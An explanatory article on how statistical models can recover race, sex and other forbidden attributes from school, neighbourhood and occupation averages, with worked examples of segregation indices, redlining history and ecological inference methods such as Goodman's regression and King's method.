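# How Models Recover Forbidden Attributes from School and Neighbourhood Averages

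## What a forbidden attribute is and how it survives removal

A statistical model can often recover a person's race, sex or another characteristic that its makers withheld, because the remaining data correlate with it. For example, a student lender's model might exclude an applicant's race but include the average loan default rate at the applicant's college. The proportions of Black and White students differ between colleges, so the rate is evidence about race even if nobody intended it to be. The lender Earnest Operations used such a rate until September 2017. The Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, a 2025 settlement, alleges that the rate penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones, which Earnest denies.

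A model in this sense is a formula that turns facts about a person into a prediction. The facts are its *features*: income, debts, years in the current job, the default rate at a college. To *train* a model, a computer takes the records of past borrowers whose outcomes the lender already knows and searches for the version of the formula whose predictions come closest to those outcomes. In the simplest kind, a linear model, training means choosing one number for each feature, its *coefficient*, which fixes how far the prediction moves when the feature rises by one unit. Suppose training has produced this formula:

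predicted chance of default = 0.01 + 0.10 × (debt ÷ income) + 0.50 × (college default rate)

For an applicant who owes 30% of a year's income and attended a college with a 4% default rate, the prediction is 0.01 + 0.03 + 0.02, or 6%. If the same applicant had attended a college with a 14% rate, the prediction would be 11%. A lender that declines everyone above 10% would approve the first application and refuse the second, though the applicant's own finances are identical.

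A *forbidden attribute* is a characteristic that a decision may not depend on, by law or by policy. Forbidden attributes vary with the decision. *What is Proxy Discrimination* (Tschantz, 2022) gives the examples of sex in hiring and a pre-existing medical condition in health insurance. For credit in the United States, the FDIC's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)*, guidance from a federal bank regulator, lists race or colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age, income from public assistance, and the exercise of certain consumer rights. People who share a value of the attribute, such as women or Black applicants, form a *protected class*. Much of the technical literature calls a protected class a "group", which can be confused with the schools and neighbourhoods over which people compute averages.

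### Features of a person and features of a group

Debt and income describe the individual applicant, while the college default rate describes the whole college. The US Department of Education publishes one rate for each college, and every applicant who studied there gets that rate, including those who have never missed a payment. A *group-level feature*, or group average, is any mean, rate or share that a modeller computes over a unit and attaches to each person in it.

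The most familiar averages come from the census, such as a district's median income or the share of its adults with a degree. Schools and colleges supply default rates, average test scores and rankings. Motor and home insurers use claim rates by postcode. Marketing firms sort people into segments and treat each person like the segment's typical member. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) describes an online tracking network that assigned each website visitor to one of 66 segments. One of these, "White Picket Fences", had a median household income just over $50,000. The bank Capital One used each visitor's segment to decide which credit card to show.

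An average can also cover a person's contacts, so each person has a slightly different group. Dwork and colleagues cite an informal study, nicknamed "Gaydar", in which researchers used the stated preferences of a man's male Facebook friends to predict whether he was interested in men. Deleting the man's own answer from his profile would have done little to hide it.

### Redlining

Lenders judged applicants by their neighbourhoods long before they had computers. Federal Reserve History's *Redlining* defines redlining as denying people credit because of where they live, even if they personally qualify. The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), a federal mortgage insurer, redlined from its first operations in 1934. Its staff held that no loan could be sound in a neighbourhood where Black people lived or might come to live, and its 1938 manual warned of "infiltration of inharmonious racial groups".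 Loan records from Baltimore, Peoria and Greensboro suggest that the FHA was to blame for redlining rather than the Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC), the agency usually blamed, whose colour-coded maps marked Black neighbourhoods red. The Chicago Fed's *Revisiting How Two Federal Housing Agencies Propagated Redlining in the 1930s* (2022) reports that the HOLC had made 90% of its loans before its mapping began, and that it lent to Black borrowers roughly in line with their share of homeowners. In Baltimore, by contrast, only 25 Black households received FHA-insured loans between 1935 and 1940. *The HOLC Maps*, by Fishback, LaVoice and colleagues, finds that racial bias in drawing the maps explains at most 4 to 20% of the concentration of Black households in the lowest-rated zones, so most of that concentration would have arisen even if the graders had no racial bias. Congress outlawed racially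 motivated redlining in the Fair Housing Act of 1968.

### Unawareness

*Unawareness* is the policy of leaving the forbidden attribute out of a model's inputs and doing nothing else. Researchers also call it blindness or treatment parity. It appeals to lawmakers because it turns a dispute about fair outcomes into a plain rule of conduct. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), for example, a creditor "shall not consider race, color, religion, national origin, or sex" in any aspect of a credit transaction, with some exceptions. Such rules reflect a principle that lawyers call anti-classification, which holds that institutions should not classify people by race or decide on that basis. *How Redundant are Redundant Encodings* (Cheng, Gallegos and colleagues, 2023) explains that substantial parts of American anti-discrimination law rest on this principle.

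Engineers like unawareness because they can comply by deleting one column. Stanford's course text *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* calls the check the easiest to do, since it only requires looking at the feature list, and the hardest to defend. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare present unawareness as the default fairness method in machine learning, then list a person's college and hometown among the features that can undermine it.

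The policy also makes disparities harder to measure. Many American lenders do not collect applicants' race, or are not allowed to, so they cannot directly compare how their decisions affect Black and White applicants. To check, they or their regulators must estimate race from other data, typically names and addresses. Cheng and colleagues point out that where these estimates work well, disparities are easy to detect, but a model with the same data could also easily infer race. Where the estimates work badly, a model is less able to infer race, but disparities are also harder to detect.

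### Two senses of redundant encoding

Researchers use the term *redundant encoding* when the remaining features still contain the information in a removed attribute. Dwork and colleagues stress that this encoding can have a discriminatory effect even if nobody knows it exists. The term has two senses, though, and evidence for one often doesn't support the other.

In the first sense, the attribute is redundant if someone could predict it from the other features. Later work usually measures this with the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (many papers write AUC). The curve plots the share of protected-class members that a predictor correctly flags against the share of non-members that it wrongly flags, as the cut-off for flagging moves from strict to lenient. The area under it is the probability that the predictor gives a randomly chosen member a higher score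 than a randomly chosen non-member, with a tie counting as half. Guessing yields 0.5 and perfect prediction yields 1.

If two colleges are the same size, and 80% of students at the first and 20% at the second belong to the protected class, a predictor that scores each student only by their college's share has an AUROC of 0.80. A random member comes from the first college with probability 0.8, and a random non-member comes from the second with probability 0.8, so the member outscores the non-member 64% of the time. The other 32% of the time that counts toward the AUROC, both come from the same college and tie. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80.

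A predictor can have a high AUROC and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. Cheng and colleagues caution that the measure can be misleadingly high when a class is small. Suppose 10 people in a population of 1,010 belong to the class, and a predictor flags 8 of them along with 50 of the other 1,000. Its AUROC is 0.875, but only about one in seven of the people it flags belongs to the class.

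Many features that are each weakly correlated with a protected attribute can together predict it well. In *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness in machine learning, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan give the example of visits to Pinterest, which at the time of writing had a small correlation with being female in the United States. One visit is almost no evidence of a person's sex, but a browsing history holds many clues of that strength. If each feature follows a bell curve in both classes, with the protected class's average higher by a fifth of a standard deviation, one feature gives an AUROC of 0.56. If the features are also independent within each class, 25 of them together give 0.76 and 100 give 0.92.

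The result of that calculation depends mostly on the features being independent, and Cheng and colleagues object that real features rarely are. If every pair of those same features has a correlation of just 0.1 within each class, 100 of them reach an AUROC of only 0.67. Thousands more would barely raise it, since each new feature mostly repeats information from the earlier ones. Whether a large data set reveals a removed attribute therefore has to be measured separately for each data set.

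The second sense of redundant encoding concerns the outcome. Write *R* for the forbidden attribute, *Z* for the remaining features and *Y* for the thing the model predicts, such as default. The attribute is redundant in this sense if a model with *R* predicts no differently from a model without it:

P(*Y* | *Z*, *R*) = P(*Y* | *Z*)

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan have this in mind when they warn that a classifier which loses the attribute will find a substitute among many other features and end up "essentially equivalent" to the one before. But as Cheng and colleagues note, the equation can also hold when the model has not recovered the attribute. First, the attribute may have no bearing on the outcome. A model that forecasts delivery times from distance and traffic loses no accuracy without the customer's religion, and it has not inferred the religion either. Second, the attribute may affect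 the outcome only through features the model already has. If race affected default only through income and savings, a model with both figures would gain nothing from race, even if those figures predicted an applicant's race poorly.

If the features determine the attribute exactly, adding the attribute cannot help, so complete redundancy in the first sense implies redundancy in the second. The reverse does not hold. A lender who drops race and loses no accuracy cannot tell from that result whether the model reconstructed race or race was never useful for the prediction. Cheng and colleagues use the first sense for this reason.

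### Capacity and use

A *proxy* is a feature, or a combination of features, that stands in for a forbidden attribute. Tschantz separates two claims that people tend to confuse when they use the word. "Zip code is a proxy for race in lending" means that American zip codes correlate with race in the data, while "the credit scoring model uses zip code as a proxy for race" describes what one particular model does.

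*Proxy capacity* is how well a feature or set of features predicts the attribute. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, measure it by training a separate classifier to predict the attribute from all the other features and reporting its AUROC. Proxy capacity can vary by place. Tschantz imagines a feature that has no correlation with the attribute across the world, a strong one in the United States, none in Georgia and a strong one again in Atlanta. It also depends on which other features are available. The language a family speaks at home is a much better clue to immigration when one knows which country the home is in. Simple models can't use some proxies. If an attribute equals the product of two features, the pair reveals it completely, but a model that can only add weighted features would struggle to extract it.

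*Proxy use* is a model's reliance on a feature for what it reveals about the forbidden attribute. A lender may hold a file of college default rates, but if its model gives the rate a coefficient of zero, the model does not use it, however well the rate could predict race.

A coefficient above zero does not show that a model uses a feature as a stand-in for the forbidden attribute, because the feature may help prediction for another reason. Tschantz's example is a genetic test for the sickle-cell variant in a model that predicts sickle-cell anaemia. The test result correlates with race, but the model relies on it heavily because the gene causes the disease. Tschantz's definition of "proxy use" is looser and covers any influence of the feature on the output. The stricter condition, that the feature influences the output because of its tie to the attribute, is called capacity-induced use. The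 college default rate is harder to classify than the gene test. Its power to predict default may come partly from the college's effect on its graduates' earnings and partly from who enrols there, and a single coefficient of 0.50 combines the two.

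## How much a group average reveals about one person

A group average, such as a college's default rate, can reveal more about one person's race or other forbidden attribute when the protected class's share varies more from group to group.

Consider a town of 1,000 people, 300 of whom belong to a protected class. The town has five neighbourhoods of equal size:

| Neighbourhood | Members of the class | Others | Class share |
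|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 190 | 5% |
| B | 20 | 180 | 10% |
| C | 30 | 170 | 15% |
| D | 80 | 120 | 40% |
| E | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| Whole town | 300 | 700 | 30% |

Suppose an observer has to guess each resident's membership as a number, where 1 means a member and 0 a non-member, and wants the smallest average squared error. Without addresses, the best guess for everybody is the town's class share, *p* = 0.30, and the average squared error is *p*(1 − *p*) = 0.21. With addresses, the best guess for each resident is the class share of the neighbourhood, *p_g*, and the error falls to 0.133. The reduction of 0.077 is the variance of the five class shares:

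Var(*p_g*) = (0.25² + 0.20² + 0.15² + 0.10² + 0.50²) / 5 = 0.077

The *segregation index*, written η² (eta squared), is that reduction as a fraction of the original error:

η² = Var(*p_g*) / [*p*(1 − *p*)] = 0.077 / 0.21 ≈ 0.37

Here, neighbourhood accounts for 37% of the variance in class membership, a fraction statisticians call R². The correlation between a person's membership and the local class share is the square root of R², or 0.61.

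The index η² is also the gap between two averages. The average member lives in a neighbourhood where 55.7% of residents are members, and the average non-member lives in one where 19% are, a gap of 36.7 percentage points. The first figure is the mean of *p_g*² divided by *p*, or 0.167 / 0.30. The second is *p* minus that mean, divided by 1 − *p*, or 0.133 / 0.70. Subtracting the second from the first gives the formula for η².

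The Educational Opportunity Project's *Measuring Segregation with the Normalized Exposure Index* (2022), a brief from a Stanford research group, defines the index by this gap. Other researchers call it the variance ratio or the relative diversity index. The Census Bureau's *Measures of Residential Segregation* calls it the correlation ratio and derives it from the isolation index, which is the 55.7% figure alone. Isolation is a poor measure of predictive power because it rises with the size of the class. If a class made up 90% of every neighbourhood, its isolation would be 90%, but knowing a person's address would not help predict whether they belonged to it.

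### A ceiling on other averages

Few models include the class share itself. A lender is more likely to have a neighbourhood's median income, which can reveal no more than η². The median is the same for all 200 residents of a neighbourhood, so it can at most identify the neighbourhood. If the five medians all differ, a flexible model can treat each one as a label and reach the full η² of 0.37.

A linear model can only follow the overall trend. If median income has a correlation of −0.8 with class share across the five neighbourhoods, its correlation with membership across the 1,000 residents is −0.8 × 0.61, or −0.48, and its R² is 0.23. The sociologist William Robinson made this gap between group and individual correlations famous in 1950. Adding the neighbourhood's house prices and crime rate could raise the linear model's R² towards 0.37, but never past it. To exceed 0.37, a model must include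 data that varies within the neighbourhood, such as a resident's school or surname.

An average of one attribute can carry information about another. A school's poverty rate, for example, gives a model some evidence about race. The Century Foundation, an American think tank, compared the proportion of pupils who qualify for free or reduced-price lunch, a common measure of low family income. In 2017–18, that proportion was 16 percentage points higher at the average Black student's school than at the average White student's school in the same metropolitan area. The Educational Opportunity Project's *Measuring Segregation* calls this kind of gap racial-economic segregation.

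### Uncertainty, accuracy and ranking

*Theil's information index*, H, measures uncertainty instead of squared error. The uncertainty, or entropy, about whether a person belongs to a class with share *p* is

E(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

The unit is the bit, and a fair coin toss has an uncertainty of one bit. For the whole town, E is 0.881 bits. For neighbourhoods A to E it is 0.286, 0.469, 0.610, 0.971 and 0.722 bits, which average 0.612. H is the share of the original uncertainty that the neighbourhood removes:

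H = (0.881 − 0.612) / 0.881 ≈ 0.31

In *Spatio-temporal changes in racial segregation and diversity in large US cities*, Dmowska and Stepinski (2023) interpret H the same way for cities with several racial groups, as the proportion by which knowing a random person's area reduces uncertainty about their race.

H is an average, so it hides large differences between residents. An observer who learns that someone lives in A can be 95% sure that the person is not a member, but one who learns that someone lives in D, where the split is close to even, is less certain than before.

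For yes-or-no guesses, the best rule is to call everyone in E a member and everyone else a non-member. This rule is correct for 820 of the 1,000 residents, or 82%, compared with 70% for calling everyone a non-member. It misses 140 of the 300 members because they live outside E.

The observer appears to do better when judged on ranking. If the observer scores each resident by the local class share, the AUROC (the chance that a random member of the class outscores a random non-member) is about 0.84.

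The gap widens when the class is small. If each neighbourhood had a tenth as many members, the AUROC would still be 0.75, but η² would drop to 0.03. The best yes-or-no rule would then be to call everyone a non-member, as it would be without addresses.

### Group size and sorting

Averages over smaller areas reveal more about each person, and splitting an area never lowers η². Suppose neighbourhood D consists of two halves of 100 people, one with a class share of 70% and the other 10%. A data set that distinguishes the halves has an η² of 0.45 instead of 0.37. Merging areas never raises η², and a data set that combines A, B and C into one district and D and E into another has an η² of 0.29.

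Stronger sorting also raises η². If the class shares were 0, 0, 0, 50 and 100%, the town would still be 30% members, but η² would be 0.76.

Small groups also raise η², even without sorting. If a town assigned people to groups of *n* at random, class shares would still differ by chance, with a variance of about *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. Dividing by *p*(1 − *p*) gives an η² of about 1/*n*, which is negligible for groups of 200 (0.005) but reaches 0.10 for groups of ten.

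This chance value arises because each person counts towards their own group's average. In a group of ten, one member adds ten percentage points to their class's share. If the average covers only a person's neighbours, or only earlier graduates of a college, the person doesn't count towards it, and under random assignment it reveals nothing about them.

If each group contains only one person, the class share is either 0 or 1, so it is the forbidden attribute itself and η² is 1. The average of any other variable is that person's own value. Mean income, for example, is the person's income, which may be a weak clue to class. Data sets can approach this limit unintentionally, for example when a modeller computes average pay by employer and some employers have only two or three staff.

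### Race in American schools and neighbourhoods

The Century Foundation computed η² between schools for 403 American metropolitan areas in 2017–18. Each racial comparison covers public and private schools and includes only students in the two groups compared. The income comparison covers only public schools.

| Students compared | Average η² | Highest metropolitan area |
|---|---|---|
| Black and White | 0.24 | Milwaukee, 0.73 |
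| Hispanic and White | 0.18 | Philadelphia, 0.59 |
| Asian and White | 0.09 | Napa, 0.48 |
| American Indian and White | 0.05 | El Centro, 0.89 |
| Low-income and other | 0.19 | Newark, 0.49 |

Black and White students are less segregated from each other in the average metropolitan area than in the five-neighbourhood town, but the index exceeds 0.5 in 39 areas and is about 0.7 in Newark, Chicago and Detroit. A school average can therefore reveal much more about a student's race in some cities than in others.

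The figure also depends on the size of the area the data cover. The Educational Opportunity Project's 2022 brief reports that, across American schools in 2020, Hispanic students made up 68.6% of the average Hispanic student's school and 19.3% of the average White student's, counting only those two groups. That gives an η² of 0.49, far above the average of 0.18 within metropolitan areas. One reason is that the national figure includes differences between regions, so a lender with customers in every state can learn from a school's region as well as from its place within a city.

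The most detailed recent figures for neighbourhoods come from *Explaining changes in US residential segregation through patterns of population change* (Elbers, 2024). It uses H, the share of uncertainty about a person's group that is removed by knowing where they live, and measures it between census blocks, the smallest units the census publishes, in 224 metropolitan areas. In 2020, knowing a Black or White resident's block removed 45% of the uncertainty about which of the two groups they belonged to, down from 58% in 1990. The 2020 figure was 31% for Hispanic and White residents and 30% for Asian and White residents. Many blocks have few residents, so part of each figure comes from chance differences between small groups.

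Carlson, Logan and Won, in *The Changing Spatial Pattern of Metropolitan Racial Segregation, 1900-2020*, used block groups, which are larger than blocks but smaller than census tracts. They found that Black–White H fell from a peak of 0.74 in 1960 to 0.39 in 2020. By this measure, an address in 2020 revealed about half as much about whether someone was Black or White as it did in 1960.

Carlson and colleagues also calculated how much of this information remains in coarser data. About 48% of the 2020 figure comes from differences between whole places, either between central cities and their suburbs or between one suburb and another. A lender that replaced each applicant's block group with the name of their town would therefore keep nearly half of the information about race. In Detroit in 2000, the split between city and suburbs alone accounted for 67%. Similarly, the Century Foundation attributes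 54% of the segregation between White and non-White students to differences between public school districts. The share is 76% in the Northeast and 41% in the South, where many districts cover a whole county.

The most widely used segregation measure is the *dissimilarity index*, the proportion of a class that would have to move for every neighbourhood to have the same mix. Like η² and H, it can be read as a measure of predictive power. If an observer flags everyone who lives where the class is over-represented, the index is the share of members flagged minus the share of non-members flagged. In the five-neighbourhood town, the observer would flag D and E, where 80% of members and 23% of non-members live, so the index is 0.57.

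*Metropolitan Segregation* (Logan and Stults, 2021) reports an average dissimilarity index of 0.55 between Black and White residents of American metropolitan areas in 2020. An index of 0.55 means that a model predicting whether a resident is Black or White from neighbourhood alone can achieve an AUROC of at least 0.77.

Logan and Stults also describe typical neighbourhoods, this time counting all residents. The average Black resident's neighbourhood is 41% Black, and the average White resident's is 9% Black. In metropolitan Detroit, the average Black resident lives in a tract that is three-quarters Black. The average Asian resident's neighbourhood is 25% Asian, several times the 6% in the average White resident's neighbourhood, but it is also 44% White. Guessing that everyone in such a neighbourhood was Asian would be wrong three times out of four.

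*70 years after Brown v. Board of Education* (Spector, 2024) reports that segregation between White and Black students rose by 64% after 1988 in the 100 largest school districts, while residential segregation fell in most large districts. The researchers attribute the recent rise to the growth of charter schools and the end of court-ordered desegregation. In those districts, a school average has therefore become a better clue to a student's race, and a home address has become a worse one.

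### Income, education and sex

Area averages match individuals less well on income and education than on race. Moss, Johnson and colleagues (2021) compared about 3.5 million American adults, surveyed in 2008, with the areas where they lived (*Comparisons of individual- and area-level socioeconomic status as proxies for individual-level measures*). They checked, for example, whether people with above-median household incomes lived in census tracts with above-median incomes. A tract typically has between 1,200 and 8,000 residents (Educational Opportunity Project, *Glossary*).

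The correlation between a person's income and their tract's income was 0.23, which is an R² of about 0.05. Sorting people by their tract's income put 38% of them on the wrong side of the median, compared with about half for random guessing. The correlation was also 0.23 for having a college degree, 0.12 for living below the poverty line and 0.05 for being unemployed. Counties predicted individual traits less well than tracts on every measure. The correlation fell to 0.16 for income but only from 0.26 to 0.25 for foreign birth, which suggests that immigrants cluster in whole counties as well as in particular neighbourhoods.

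These figures understate what a tract reveals, because Moss and colleagues recorded only whether each tract was above or below the median. Classifying the five neighbourhoods only as above or below the town's class share would cut η² from 0.37 to 0.29. Correcting the income figures for a loss of that proportion would still leave them well below the figures for race. The school data allow a closer comparison because they use one index for the same metropolitan areas. The difference there is smaller, with 0.19 for low income and 0.24 for Black and White students, but it widens in the most segregated places, such as Milwaukee, where the figures are 0.46 and 0.73.

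The sex ratio barely varies between neighbourhoods, since men and women mostly share homes. If five neighbourhoods ranged from 48 to 52% female, η² would be 0.0008 and the AUROC 0.52, hardly better than guessing. Age usually falls in between. Most areas have a mix of ages, but knowing that someone lives in a retirement community or a student district can be almost enough to identify their age group.

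Other groupings can reveal sex easily, and the name of a single-sex school reveals it completely. Occupations also divide men and women, and the same indices apply to them. If two occupations are the same size, and one is 90% female and the other 10%, η² is 0.64 and the AUROC is 0.90. A lender that used average pay in the applicant's occupation could therefore bring in a lot of information about sex, while median neighbourhood income would add almost none.

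## What group data can and cannot say about individuals

Neighbourhoods with more members of a protected class can have higher default rates even when members and their neighbours default equally often. The averages alone therefore don't support the conclusion that members default more often than their neighbours.

*Ecological inference* means drawing conclusions about individuals from data on groups. The *ecological fallacy* is the mistake of assuming that a pattern across groups must also hold among individuals. "Ecological" here refers to people's surroundings. *A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem* (King, 1997) dates this usage to at least the late 1800s. The psychologist E. L. Thorndike described the fallacy in 1939 and Selvin named it in 1958, according to an article quoted in *Further evidence of a longstanding principle of statistics* (Gelman, 2011).

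### Robinson's correlations

The best-known demonstration is Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), which used 1930 census figures for Americans aged ten and over. In those figures, 16.3% of Black people and 2.7% of White people were illiterate. Robinson calculated the correlation between race and illiteracy across individuals, then between the percentages of Black and illiterate residents across areas. He did the same for foreign birth.

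| Correlation of illiteracy with | Individuals | 48 states | Nine census divisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being Black | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |
| Being born abroad | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |

The group correlations between race and illiteracy have the same sign as the individual correlation but are much larger. For foreign birth, the group correlations have the opposite sign from the individual one. Immigrants were about three times as likely as native-born Americans to be illiterate (9.9% against 3.1%), but they had tended to settle in states where the native-born were more literate, so states with more immigrants had less illiteracy.

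Percentages can mislead about individuals because they are calculated only from each area's totals. New England had 76,000 Black residents and 244,000 illiterate residents. Those totals would be the same whether none or all of the Black residents were illiterate. The census counted about 4,000 illiterate Black residents.

Robinson also gave a formula that links the correlations:

*r_e* = [*r* − *r_w* √(1 − η_X²) √(1 − η_Y²)] / (η_X η_Y)

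Here *r_e* is the correlation across areas, *r* is the correlation across all individuals, and *r_w* is the average correlation among individuals within the same area. The correlation ratios η_X and η_Y measure how strongly X and Y cluster by area. If X is class membership, η_X² is the segregation index.

Most variables cluster weakly, which makes the denominator small and usually makes the group correlation much larger than the individual one. Merging areas into bigger ones raises the average correlation within areas, which lowers *r_e*, but it also reduces both correlation ratios, which raises *r_e*. Robinson found that the fall in the ratios has a considerably larger effect, which is why the figure for race rises from 0.773 to 0.946 when divisions replace states. Coarser data therefore tend to show a stronger correlation between averages, even though they reveal less about each person.

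Robinson concluded that group correlations cannot substitute for individual ones. The two are equal only if the correlation within areas is at least as large as the individual correlation, which he thought never happened in practice. His own figures for foreign birth are a counterexample. The individual correlation is positive and the group correlation is negative, which his formula allows only if the correlation within areas is larger than the individual one. The example still supports his conclusion, since the group correlation is even more misleading for foreign birth than for race.

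### Two explanations for the same default rates

Suppose the five neighbourhoods have default rates of 10.5, 11, 11.5, 14 and 18%. At least two different worlds could produce them.

In *Case 1*, members of the protected class have a 20% chance of default and others have a 10% chance, wherever they live. In *Case 2*, everyone in a neighbourhood has the same chance of default, equal to 10% plus a tenth of the protected class's share of the neighbourhood's population.

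| Neighbourhood | Class share | Default rate | Case 1: members | Case 1: others | Case 2: everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 10.5% | 20% | 10% | 10.5% |
| B | 10% | 11% | 20% | 10% | 11% |
| C | 15% | 11.5% | 20% | 10% | 11.5% |
| D | 40% | 14% | 20% | 10% | 14% |
| E | 80% | 18% | 20% | 10% | 18% |

Neighbourhood E has 160 members and 40 others, and 36 of these 200 people are defaulters. In Case 1, 32 of the defaulters are members and 4 are not. In Case 2, about 29 are members and 7 are not.

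Across the whole town, the default rate is 10 percentage points higher among members than among others in Case 1, and 3.7 points higher in Case 2 (15.6% against 11.9%). Membership makes no difference to risk within a neighbourhood in Case 2, but members are more likely to live in the riskier neighbourhoods. Across the five neighbourhoods, the correlation between class share and default rate is exactly 1 in both cases, but across individuals, the correlation between membership and default is only 0.14 in Case 1 and 0.05 in Case 2.

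The difficulty is a shortage of equations. Each neighbourhood's default rate is a weighted average:

default rate = class share × members' rate + (1 − class share) × others' rate

For each neighbourhood, an observer knows the overall default rate and the share of residents in each class, but not the default rate within either class. Across the town's five neighbourhoods, there are therefore five equations for ten unknowns.

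### Duncan–Davis bounds

In 1953 the sociologists Otis Dudley Duncan and Beverly Davis proposed calculating the highest and lowest rates that the totals allow. If all 36 defaulters in E were members, the members' default rate would be 36/160, or 22.5%. If none were, it would be zero. By the same reasoning, the rate among the 40 others lies between 0 and 90%. Calculating these bounds requires no assumptions about behaviour, and both cases fall within them.

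The bounds are usually tighter for the majority in a group. In neighbourhood A, where 190 of the 200 residents are non-members, the non-members' default rate must lie between 5.8 and 11.1%, but the members' rate could be anything from 0 to 100%. Adding up the extremes for all five neighbourhoods gives a town-wide rate of 0 to 39% for members and 1.9 to 18.6% for non-members, so the bounds don't establish whether members or non-members default more often.

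King points out that many researchers made such bounds wider than necessary by calculating them from district totals instead of adding up the bounds for smaller areas. With only the town's totals, the upper limit for members would be 43% instead of 39%. Using smaller areas sometimes narrows the bounds enough to give a useful answer. From 250 voting precincts in a Pennsylvania state senate district, King could place turnout among non-Hispanic residents between 29.5 and 36.5%, although the range for Hispanic residents was 0.1 to 43.7%. By contrast, *Partial Identification of Individual-Level Parameters Using Aggregate Data in a Nonparametric Model* (2024) reports very wide bounds on gaps in pass rates, and added assumptions about the direction of the relationships narrowed the bounds only slightly.

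### Goodman's regression

The statistician Leo Goodman suggested a way to get a single answer, also in 1953. Fit a straight line to the groups' averages, then extend it to an imaginary group with no members of the class and to one with nobody else. For the town, the line is

default rate = 10% + 0.10 × class share

The line gives 10% at a class share of zero and 20% at a class share of 100%, so Goodman's regression estimates a default rate of 10% for non-members and 20% for members. These estimates are exactly right in Case 1. In Case 2 the true rates are 11.9% and 15.6%, so the regression estimates a gap almost three times the true one.

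The method works if each class's default rate is unrelated to that class's share of the neighbourhood. Goodman advised against using it otherwise, but many researchers did. King suggests that the procedure should be called "Goodman's regression when Goodman's assumptions are not met". The method became a standard tool for expert witnesses in American voting rights cases, where it sometimes produced impossible results, such as a turnout of −20% among African Americans.

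In 1991 the statistician David Freedman and colleagues proposed the opposite assumption, that members and others in the same neighbourhood behave alike. Their *neighbourhood model* assigns every resident the local default rate, then averages those rates separately for each group. The result is 15.6% for members and 11.9% for others, which is right in Case 2 and wrong in Case 1. In *Monotone Ecological Inference*, Elzayn, Goldin and colleagues (2025) prove that the neighbourhood model's estimate of the gap always equals Goodman's multiplied by the segregation index, here 10 points × 0.37, or 3.7 points. The choice between the two methods therefore matters most where segregation is low.

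Zax (2018), in *Sixty Years of Goodman's Identity*, disputes the common view that data cannot distinguish these models. Zax objects that the usual comparison lets default rates vary with class share in the neighbourhood model but not in Goodman's. If rates may vary in both, Goodman's model predicts a curve, which a researcher can test for by adding the square of the class share to the regression. A clear curve would count against a straight-line neighbourhood model, but finding no curve would not distinguish the models, because Case 1 and Case 2 both produce a perfectly straight line. The test also requires knowing how rates would vary with class share.

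### King's method

The political scientist Gary King combined the bounds with a statistical model. His method starts by finding every pair of rates that could explain each neighbourhood's average. For E, those pairs lie on the line

others' rate = 90% − 4 × members' rate

Each neighbourhood has its own line. King assumes that the true pairs for all the neighbourhoods come from a single bell-shaped distribution, cut off at 0 and 100%. In the basic version, this distribution doesn't depend on class share. A computer finds the distribution that best fits the whole set of lines and uses it to estimate where each neighbourhood probably sits on its line. The estimates always stay within the bounds, so an estimated default rate can't be negative.

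In the example town, all five lines cross at one point, where members default at 20% and others at 10%. A distribution packed tightly around that point fits best, so the basic method gives the same answer as Goodman's regression. The true pairs of default rates in Case 2 are on the same five lines, but at different points (10.5% for both groups in A, 18% for both in E).

King anticipated this problem and extended his method so that the centre of the distribution can shift with class share. He argued that the bounds and the uneven scatter of real data contain information that Goodman's regression discards and that can help distinguish the possibilities. This information doesn't help in the town, because both cases fit the bounds and the averages have no scatter. King also tested the method on data where the individual answers were available, including voter registration by race in the 1960s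 South and poverty by sex in 3,187 areas of South Carolina, and reported accurate estimates.

Critics questioned how far that success would extend. In *If the Assumption Fits*, Tam Cho argued that the basic version's assumptions are often inappropriate for group data and that the extended version is usually difficult to apply properly. Freedman and colleagues reviewed the book in 1998 and found that, in their test data, King's estimates were far from the truth, the neighbourhood model came closer, and King's diagnostic checks did not reliably identify the failures.

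King (1999), in *The Future of Ecological Inference Research*, replied that the review raised interesting issues but contained misrepresentations. He had already conceded in his book that no method, including his own, would be accurate every time. He had also criticised the neighbourhood model there as implausible, since decades of surveys show that Black and White Americans vote differently. His other criticism was that the model depends on arbitrary boundaries, as the town illustrates. If a mapmaker merged A and E in Case 2, members in the merged district would default at 17.6% and others at 11.8%, so the model's assumption would no longer hold. This is a good reason not to adopt the neighbourhood model as a general method, but it doesn't rule out Case 2 in a particular town.

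King later moved towards ranges instead of single answers. *Ecological Regression With Partial Identification*, by Jiang, King and colleagues, lets each class's rate rise or fall in a straight line with class share. They collected 8,430 data sets in which the true answer was known. Their rule for using the new bounds applied to 88% of these. In those data sets, the new bounds were on average about 44% narrower than the Duncan–Davis range and contained the true answer about 99% of the time.

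Elzayn and colleagues narrow the range by assuming the direction of two differences. If members default at least as often as non-members in the same neighbourhood, and both groups default at least as often where the share of members is higher, the town's gap must lie between 3.7 and 10 points. The same approach, applied to American county data, gave Covid-19 vaccination rates of 61 to 81% among Democrats and 33 to 56% among Republicans. The researchers used individual records for about a million people to check that the assumption was reasonable.

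In the latest comparison, *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference*, Kuriwaki and McCartan (2026) tested old and new single-answer methods on election data with known answers. All of the methods tended to exaggerate how differently racial groups vote, partly because Black voters in heavily Black neighbourhoods have a disproportionate influence on the estimate for all Black voters. They show that adjusting for other characteristics of an area can remove the bias, provided that among areas alike in those characteristics, each group's behaviour is unrelated to its local share. Group data alone can't confirm that this condition holds.

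### Contextual effects

People in the same demographic group may behave differently depending on who lives around them, which social scientists call a *contextual effect*. In the 1968 presidential election, the segregationist George Wallace did better in North Carolina counties with larger Black populations, where white voters supported him more strongly. In a survey that Kuriwaki and McCartan cite, only 0.3% of Black respondents who had voted in the former Confederate states reported voting for him, so it would be wrong to infer from the North Carolina figures that Black voters favoured him. In South Carolina, Wallace did worse in counties with larger Black populations.

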